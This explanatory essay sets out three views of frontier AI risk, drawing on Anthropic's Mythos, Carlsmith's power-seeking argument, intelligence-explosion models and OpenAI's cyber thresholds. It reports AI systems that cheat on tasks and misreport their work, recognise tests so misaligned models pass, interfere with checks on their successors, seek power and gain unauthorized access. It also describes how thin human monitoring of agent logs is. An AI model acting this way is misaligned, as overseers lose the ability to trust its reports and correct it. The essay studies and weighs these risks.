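# Three views of frontier AI risk: existential threat, overstated capability, or a change in operations

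## What the three positions say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people think these models could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Others think the models are less capable than companies and commentators claim. A third group thinks they change how organisations must work. The disagreement is older than any single model, but it became unusually easy to see in April 2026, when one company announced a model and declined to release it.

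Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside testers later examined this claim. Anthropic expected other developers, including some less careful ones, to reach the same level before long. It therefore kept the model from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

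Anthropic's stated goal was to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records that the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

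The first reactions came within days. Finance ministers and central bankers were meeting in Washington that month, and the model dominated their talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, dismissed the restricted rollout as "fear-based marketing". Business Today's *Inside Claude Mythos, the AI is forcing a rethink of global cybersecurity* quotes him comparing it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that other critics recalled 2019, when OpenAI claimed its model GPT-2 was too powerful for general release.

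Some security practitioners disagreed with both camps. In mid-2026, the trade magazine Computer Weekly ran opinion pieces about Mythos by people in the industry, as part of its Security Think Tank series. In Computer Weekly's *Why frontier AI must be stress-tested before CISOs trust it*, Haris Pylarinos of the training company Hack The Box wrote that some people call frontier models an existential cyber security threat and others call them overhyped technology that disappoints in real conditions. He rejected the choice between danger and hype. (A CISO, or chief information security officer, is the executive responsible for an organisation's security.) Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout made a similar objection in Computer Weekly's *What frontier AI actually means for enterprise security*, where he described Mythos as "a tempo shift". A three-way split also appeared outside the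 magazine, when the British professional body CIISec asked in the title of a blog post, *Is Anthropic's Mythos a security reckoning*, whether the model was a reckoning, a marketing ploy or a distraction.

Almost everyone in this exchange had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and the Computer Weekly contributors work for firms that supply security products, advice or training, so the view that organisations need immediate help suits them too. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, concludes that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent can verify them. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, though claims made with a commercial motive can still be true.

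### From a flaw to a fix

Much of the argument over Mythos depends on a few security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. FFmpeg, which many applications use to encode and decode video, contained one for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had reached the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. When Mythos Preview found the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or uses it.

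To do damage with a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using it. For a video program, this would probably be a doctored file that makes the program misbehave when somebody opens it. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. Attackers then build an exploit, while defenders report the flaw to the people who maintain the software. A tool for finding flaws therefore helps both, as NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* explains to a general audience.

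Anthropic reported the FFmpeg flaw to the maintainers. Maintainers who receive such reports must triage them, deciding which vulnerabilities are real, which matter and which to fix first. A few hundred reports at once, some of them mistaken, can occupy a small project for months. Maintainers then issue a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. FFmpeg's maintainers had issued theirs by the time Anthropic described the flaw publicly.

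A patch protects only the copies of the software that receive it. Every company that builds FFmpeg into its own product has to adopt the new version, check that nothing else breaks and send the update to its customers. Attackers can study the published patch to learn where the flaw is in machines that haven't been updated.

The FFmpeg flaw had been patched by the time Anthropic made its announcement. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found had not, as David Lindner, the CISO of Contrast Security, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. For many of these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Attackers can't use the hash, but once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the details and anyone can check that they match it.

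### Three claims and three questions

The existential position is that frontier AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. The overstatement position is that claims about frontier AI's abilities or dangers go beyond the evidence. The operational position is that frontier AI changes the speed, cost and volume of work enough to require new practices, and that these can keep the risk tolerable.

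These positions are closer to answers to three different questions, though they look like three answers to one, roughly "how worried should anyone be?"

The existential position is a claim about how bad the worst outcome could be, so a person can hold it while thinking that today's models are nowhere near dangerous enough to cause that outcome. Much of the worry is about their successors. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a group of technologists, philosophers and writers who expect models to build better models, which build better ones in turn, until their abilities strain economies, laws and governments.

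The overstatement position concerns how capable AI systems are and how much harm those capabilities cause. Its proponents respond to specific claims about what a model can do or what harm will follow, arguing that the evidence supports less. The position therefore has a different version for each claim it disputes. Someone sceptical of claims about Mythos may accept claims about AI in medicine.

The operational position is about what people should now do differently. It depends on more modest factual claims than the other two positions. If attackers can find and exploit flaws in days instead of weeks, a company that installs patches every quarter has a problem, regardless of whether the same technology will one day threaten humanity or whether Anthropic's marketing was fair.

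Since the three positions answer different questions, one person can be worried about one question and calm about another. A hospital's head of security might believe, without contradiction, that advanced AI could cause human extinction this century, that Anthropic oversold Mythos, and that her hospital has until winter to halve the time it takes to install patches. The positions are not fully independent, though. The operational position includes the claim that new practices can keep the risk tolerable, and someone who expects humanity to lose control of AI will reject that claim for the risk they care about most.

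A framing is a choice of which question to ask about a risk, which evidence counts and which response seems natural. It often shapes people's conclusions before anyone has made an argument. In mid-June 2026, after an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department, users around the world abruptly lost access to two much-anticipated frontier models. One could take this as news about how dangerous the models are, or about whether a government had overreacted. A later contribution to the same series, Computer Weekly's *Stop debating frontier AI*, sets the wider debate aside and focuses on dependence on suppliers. It argues that an organisation whose defences depend on a single model can lose them overnight, so it should build them to work with several. This advice is useful, but it doesn't address how dangerous the models are.

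### Two meanings of "existential"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "existential", which has different meanings in the two debates. In the debate about AI in general, an existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its control over its own future. In computer security, the word usually refers to the survival of an organisation, an infrastructure or, in the extreme case, a state. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) used the word in this second sense when it considered whether Mythos was an immediate "existential threat to business". It allowed that Mythos might not be, and placed the actual risk between the alarmed and the dismissive views.

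The security meaning covers threats of very different scales. The narrowest is an attack from which a single company cannot recover. A broader one is a threat to the financial system. GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, cites an International Monetary Fund analysis in which extreme losses from a cyber incident could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. The broadest is described by JP Mishra, who runs the security company Deep Algorithms. In Deccan Herald's *Mythos Crosses the AI Security Threshold*, he claims that with Mythos offence "permanently and irreversibly beats defence", and that every power grid and bank on the planet is exposed. "Irreversibly" also appears in the existential position, where it describes humanity's loss of control over its future. Mishra uses it to describe the balance between attackers and defenders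 of computer systems.

The cyber-catastrophe claim is that AI hacking could overwhelm an organisation, an infrastructure or a state. It is narrower than the existential position, and the distinction matters for two reasons. First, when a bank fails, other banks, regulators and courts remain to clear up and learn from the failure, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. Second, companies and power grids have failed before, so analysts can study how often that happens and what it costs, but they have no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk.

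People can accept that AI endangers humanity or that it leaves banks more exposed to attack without accepting both. In Insurance Business' *Mythos may not be an evil AI hacker*, a specialist named Brooks denies that Mythos is Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but says it would speed up attackers who got hold of it. A bank therefore learns very little about its own exposure from finding no sign of a hostile machine mind in Mythos, and a bad year for banks would not by itself show that humanity is in danger.

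### Neither harmless nor minor

An AI system can be dangerous even when claims about it are overstated. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bets that Mythos is probably not as bad as Anthropic suggests. He still credits the company with restraint for holding the model back, and he wants government oversight of releases, an international agency and a treaty. He argues that a system can do harm without being generally intelligent or even reliable. ChatGPT cannot dependably run a timer, he writes, yet people have linked it to delusions and suicides. He adds that outsiders cannot tell justified alarm from advertising, which he considers another reason for oversight.

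Sceptics also differ over what people overstate. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, from the security consultancy TrustedSec, accepts that Mythos is good at finding flaws and helping to write exploits. It argues that defenders give this too much priority, because stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws remain the bigger problem for most organisations. Lindner, speaking to Quiroz-Gutierrez, doubted that finding more flaws changes anything, since his profession already has a backlog of flaws that it does not fix. In the same article, the investor Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was withholding the model for security reasons or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. His question is about Anthropic's motive, and either answer would be compatible with a very capable model.

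The operational view treats the risk as urgent, though the word "operational" may suggest housekeeping that can wait. In Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems*, Ellie Hurst of the consultancy Advent IM calls Mythos "an accelerant" and sees no need to imagine a machine plotting collapse. But she warns that the time available to fix a flaw may in some cases become so short that organisations should start by assuming an attacker is already inside. She worries most about government, defence and critical infrastructure, because they run old technology that they can seldom take offline for repairs.

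Members of the operational camp disagree about how large the change is. In Computer Weekly's *Mythos is turning up the heat on risk, not rewriting the rules*, Martin Riley of the security provider Bridewell considers the techniques familiar and advises organisations to do what they should already be doing, only faster and better. Aditya K Sood of the networking company Aryaka is much more alarmed. In Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI models could be an adversary's force multiplier*, he tells CISOs to assume that attackers may have a working exploit for a critical vulnerability within 24 hours of its disclosure, and warns that those who treat the change as an incremental update may never catch up.

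## The argument that frontier AI could end or permanently disempower humanity

The existential position rests on a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counts a risk as existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently limit what that life could become. The second condition can cover futures in which people survive but have lost any say over what happens next. Because the limit must be permanent, the definition excludes many horrors, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. Bostrom classed these as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them, but he added that this did not make them acceptable.

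The definition is hard to apply. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people had moved to comparably good settlements on other planets. The extinction of Earth's life would still be an existential catastrophe, however, even if unrelated aliens survived elsewhere. The phrase "what life could become" is even vaguer. If it means the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021) raises this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and leaves it open. Human extinction qualifies on any of these readings, but whether a permanent loss of control also qualifies is one of the steps in the argument.

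### Six premises and their product

In a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith considers whether people will lose control of AI systems by 2070 in a way that permanently ends human influence. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

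He worries about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A misaligned APS system might try to spread and to stop people from shutting it down, unlike contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up but has no goals.

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, which let him multiply the probabilities.

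| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
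| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, though his note on the change gives only the new total.

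These are one person's judgements, and he describes them as unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may bias his view in ways he can't correct.

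The table is more useful for showing where a disagreement matters. Someone who is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070 but accepts Carlsmith's other numbers gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Raising the figure for the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%. Someone who thinks people would almost always contain the damage might cut the fifth figure from 40% to 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. Because Carlsmith's lowest figures are 40%, raising any single figure to 100% cannot lift the total above 12.8%. A sceptic can therefore bring the total close to zero by refuting one premise, but someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has to disagree with several of Carlsmith's figures.

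Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagrees with Carlsmith in several places. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It depends on whether APS systems will be feasible, whether aligning them will be much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones, and whether misaligned ones will disempower humanity. Carlsmith put the probabilities at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Soares put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%, and he thought even that was a little low. Most of the gap comes from combining the disagreements. Replacing only Carlsmith's feasibility figure with Soares's raises Carlsmith's total to 6%, while replacing only the alignment figure raises it to 12%, and only the disempowerment figure to 22%.

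### What long chains of premises hide

Some of Soares's colleagues think the method itself produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so they write down 80%. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve multiply to 7%, so an author can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough premises.

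Readers can also struggle to take the earlier premises into account. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which alignment turned out to be hard, companies deployed dangerous systems anyway, and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world would have learned a good deal about how badly their institutions cope. A reader who answers from the present day will probably be too optimistic. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who treats the number of controversial steps as a reason for doubt, argues that readers can still make this mistake when they remind themselves to condition on the earlier stages. It also repeats Yudkowsky's complaint that staged estimates leave out alternative routes to the same end.

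In defending his method, Carlsmith accepts that using more premises can artificially lower the total probability, but he replies that combining them can hide conditions that must all hold. People who judge a single vivid story about machines taking over, rather than each step in it, may never notice how many separate things have to happen.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's conjunctive approach with a later, disjunctive one by Soares. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires every condition to hold, so it can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Choosing between the models therefore settles much of the answer before any evidence is considered. Carlsmith concedes that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking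 AI before 2070, because some could happen without all six premises being true. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is the right way to estimate the one path he describes, but it doesn't measure the paths he left out. His numbers are therefore useful for locating disagreements, but the total deserves little weight.

### Objections to each premise

Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, doubts that today's models are early versions of systems that plan and act better than people. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he calls them narrow products of statistical training, powerful but with no strategic awareness. Progress since he wrote makes the "narrow" part harder to defend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days,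 whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take a few seconds. The same systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Ability is therefore uneven, but the premise allows developers until 2070 to build systems that plan and act better than people. On this record, Carlsmith's 65% looks low, if anything.

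The incentive premise had a more interesting weakness when Carlsmith wrote. Perhaps collections of specialised programs could do most valuable work without any collection planning as a whole, in which case few people would need an APS system. Companies have since put their effort into AI agents instead, which are models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own disclosures, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work inside the company at any one time in August 2026. Claude's sessions there spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Each remaining human step holds up the work more as the other steps get faster, so a company in a race has a reason to remove it. This doesn't prove that the agents understand power in Carlsmith's sense,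 but it does show that customers and developers want systems that can plan.

Alignment is one of the two premises Carlsmith found least convincing, along with disempowerment. Present training methods search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour. Developers do not write the system's objectives directly and cannot reliably read them afterwards. The best objection is that developers may only need a system that avoids seeking power in the situations it will actually meet, which is easier to achieve than perfect alignment. Strong selection against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, especially if developers also restrict what the system can reach. Fear of lawsuits or regulation gives them reason to test before release. El Louadi goes further and claims that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, although he cites no source. He also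 interprets the models' flattery of users as excessive deference, the opposite of power-seeking.

Selection of this kind only works against behaviour that the tests can detect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists, as a precondition of the argument, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that could tell the difference might behave well only when it was being tested. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, write that models are getting better at recognising tests. Standard alignment tests recently failed to separate ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one named "Hacker-Opus". A good test result is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, though this is not evidence that the production models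 are misaligned. Flattery also supports El Louadi's argument less than he thinks, because developers were trying to train honest assistants and got flattering ones.

The usual explanation for why a misaligned system would seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same things useful. A system that manages a shipping company and one that looks for a cancer drug would both do better with more money and computing power, and with nobody able to switch them off. Some researchers have tried to prove a general version of this mathematically. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to such theorems and applies them to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even a sound theorem about ideal agents in a simplified world would not establish how a trained system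 behaves in the real one.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith raised a related doubt, that future systems might plan only in limited ways. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking every other step that would help them survive it. The game-playing program AlphaStar planned cleverly in StarCraft, but its plans would not have worked as strategy anywhere else. The existential argument can hold despite these objections because it requires only some deployed systems to seek power, and Carlsmith deliberately built his version without the mathematics of ideal agents. The AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did gain unauthorized access in pursuit of a task. Still, Carlsmith's threshold for the harm he is concerned with is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

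If misaligned systems do start causing serious damage, the best reason for hope is that people respond to disasters. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the US built less nuclear power. Fewer states have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He expects increasingly severe AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps even worldwide bans on some systems, and these responses might well be enough.

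He also describes how it could fail. If safe methods are expensive, the careful companies will fall behind the careless ones. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment and act only once resistance was unlikely to succeed. Soares expects less warning than Carlsmith does, because he thinks ability arrives in jumps. In his example, a system that gets 90% of the way to a design for microscopic machines doesn't get machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith answers that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that aeroplanes took time to gain the range to cross the Atlantic.

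Soares imagines a single system whose machines spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and kill them all at the same moment. Scenarios like this assume that intelligence by itself confers power, which some proponents of the operational position dispute. Carlsmith observes that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, engineered diseases and nearly unlimited hacking. Soares thinks those abilities are well within reach of a sufficiently intelligent system. Nobody has an experiment that could settle this disagreement, which accounts for much of the gap between the 5% and 77% estimates.

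A few people reject the last premise, though it looks almost trivial. They hope that very intelligent systems will discover what is truly valuable and pursue it, so a future without human control might still be good. Carlsmith replies with the example of a chess program built to lose. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to discover that it ought to win. He objects to humans losing power by accident, before anyone has understood the choice. He doesn't claim that they should hold it forever, and he thinks that sharing it with AI systems may one day be right.

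### AI systems that build AI systems

People can correct mistakes only if they have time to notice them, so the risk depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. The idea that AI could build ever better AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would set off an "intelligence explosion". Carlsmith gives this idea less weight than some others do, but he agrees that faster progress would leave less time to correct mistakes.

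Chan and colleagues give the most careful recent account of how an "intelligence explosion" could happen, by which they mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less. The co-authors include academic critics of the industry, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people inside it, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their account, AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge the workforce again. If systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the few thousand people such companies employ now.

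Several things could slow the cycle. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and some models need data that the internet cannot supply fast enough. A few tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time and delay everything that depends on them. Training a large model can take three months or more, however fast the rest of the research goes.

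Researchers have tried hardest to measure the first of these obstacles. They use the returns to research effort, written *r*, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rate at which discoveries get harder. Even after full automation, progress fades if *r* is below 1. It continues at a steady pace if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

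That is a large conclusion to draw from limited historical data and a simple model. The evidence is mixed on whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues also have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They conclude that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but they give no probability for it.

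Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the cycle can already sustain itself. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. In simplified notation, progress accelerates without extra people or computing power if

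*s* + (*c* × *d*) > 1

*s* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient, not counting AI's help. The same 1% gain raises AI capability by *c*%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by *d*%. The total effect is therefore *s* + *cd*. With the invented values *s* = 0.4, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the total is 0.9 and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *d* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. Good's reasoning left out the possibility that the total is below 1, in which case machines design better machines but progress still slows.

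Cunningham and colleagues then use real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since companies launched coding agents is about 9%, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. The condition therefore does not hold at present, although the figure has been rising.

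This is compatible with the higher estimates of *r*, because those apply to a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe the present, when people still do part of it. The papers are not independent, however, because Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Cunningham paper when they write that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

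Measurements from inside the companies look more dramatic. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, though Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index needs an outside check.

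Automating a share of the work also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same proportion. If Claude takes over a quarter of the research and the slowest quarter still waits for people, the company may progress little faster than before. METR, which tests AI systems, has looked at speed more directly. Pistillo and colleagues cite its finding that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems used inside the company have probably contributed. Automated research should help most with well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". By November 2026 the company was saying that it might soon meet this threshold, which implies that it did not think it had yet.

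The trend matters for the existential argument even if no explosion follows. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent helps to train its successor, passes on its faults and interferes with the tests that might reveal them. People would have to notice this in an enormous volume of activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the general direction of research and decide which models to release. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about what happens when companies hand those decisions to AI as well. Automation could also reduce the risk. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up safety research, and that systems may surpass people in a few fields long before they do so in general, which would give societies more time to adapt.

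### Near-certainty and rejection

Yudkowsky and Soares made the most extreme version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds an AI far more intelligent than people, using methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The claim sets no date, and a person could accept it but think extinction unlikely because governments will prevent anyone from building such a system. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the chance that nobody manages to build APS systems by 2070, so the two claims are not directly comparable. But even if those systems were certain to be feasible by then, his other figures would give only 7.9%.

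Soares explained his much higher estimate in comments from 2021. He thinks that building a system that defers to people "all the way down" would require a mastery of its inner workings that researchers are nowhere near. He also thinks that people would have to use AI in a precise way that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system and leaves the future in good hands, while an AI indifferent to humanity could choose from a much wider range of crude and destructive actions.

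These are serious reasons for thinking that the problem is hard, but to be nearly certain of catastrophe, one must also believe that the gradual route will fail, along with every attempt to correct a weaker system first and every limited way of using AI safely. Soares himself placed most of his hope in some surprise he had not yet thought of. Researchers' forecasts about AI have so little evidence behind them that it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that no such surprise will come.

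In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi attacks the book from the opposite side. He also attacks *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. He treats the thesis as a chain from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and argues that the record of 2023 to 2025 supports none of these links. He says that no system had improved itself in a sustained way without human help, that people had come up with every major advance in model design, and that performance had risen smoothly as computing power grew.

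His factual point about sustained self-improvement still looks right, since Cunningham and colleagues also find no self-sustaining acceleration. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He argues that research is yielding less because annual spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. A smooth relationship between computing power and performance also does not show whether people or AI systems do the research. He quotes a review by "McKenzie et al." for one of his central claims, but the review does not appear in his reference list.

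The evidence El Louadi relied on is also out of date. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people chose only the direction. Neither case is the new model architecture that El Louadi asked for, but both go beyond what he thought the evidence of 2025 supported. He did write that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

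Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so it would stand even if El Louadi were right that none is coming. Systems could become dangerous over several decades and people could still fail to control them. El Louadi argues that scholars should give catastrophe a low probability until someone produces concrete, replicable evidence of the abilities and failures involved. That is good practice for dangers that appear on a small scale before a large one. Carlsmith expects AI to cause small failures first, but he still put the chance that these warnings would be too few, or that people would ignore them, high enough to worry about. El Louadi also thinks that talk of extinction distracts governments from job losses and the power of a few companies, which may be true but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

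## The argument that AI hacking could cause a catastrophe

In this argument, people who want money, secrets or a military advantage would cause the catastrophe using AI that follows their instructions. The AI would not have to turn on its makers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly treats cyber offence as a catastrophic risk separate from loss of control. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, which draws on seven former officials and security experts, describes their fear of an attack that shuts hospitals, blacks out cities and disrupts core government systems.

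The argument has four premises: AI models can find and use serious vulnerabilities; this ability will spread from careful companies to people who want to misuse it; attackers will gain more from it than defenders; and many important systems could fail together and take a long time to repair. A catastrophe requires strong versions of all four at about the same time, because weak versions would only mean more crime and more expensive security.

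### What "Critical" means

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" cyber capability, OpenAI explains, if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems from a distance, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the level above, "Critical", which a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions:

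- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems (those set up to resist attack), with no human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

A model at the High level may still serve as an expert's assistant, while a model at the Critical level can carry out the whole task once a person gives it a goal.

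On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still testing. By 1 September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. That score was weak evidence because those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. In tests led by experts, it also built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

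The level describes what a model can do, and OpenAI still released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to block the remaining 8.5% of attempts.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and approved its own safeguards, so outside evidence matters. In December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network in which testers run attacks) that imitates a research company's network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the range's designers had planted no route in. Both models still obtained the target administrator credential in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI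 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The hardened network had automated protection but no security team. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He nevertheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest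 models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. The first premise therefore looks sound for networks without an active security team, but unproven for the rest.

### How quickly the ability spreads

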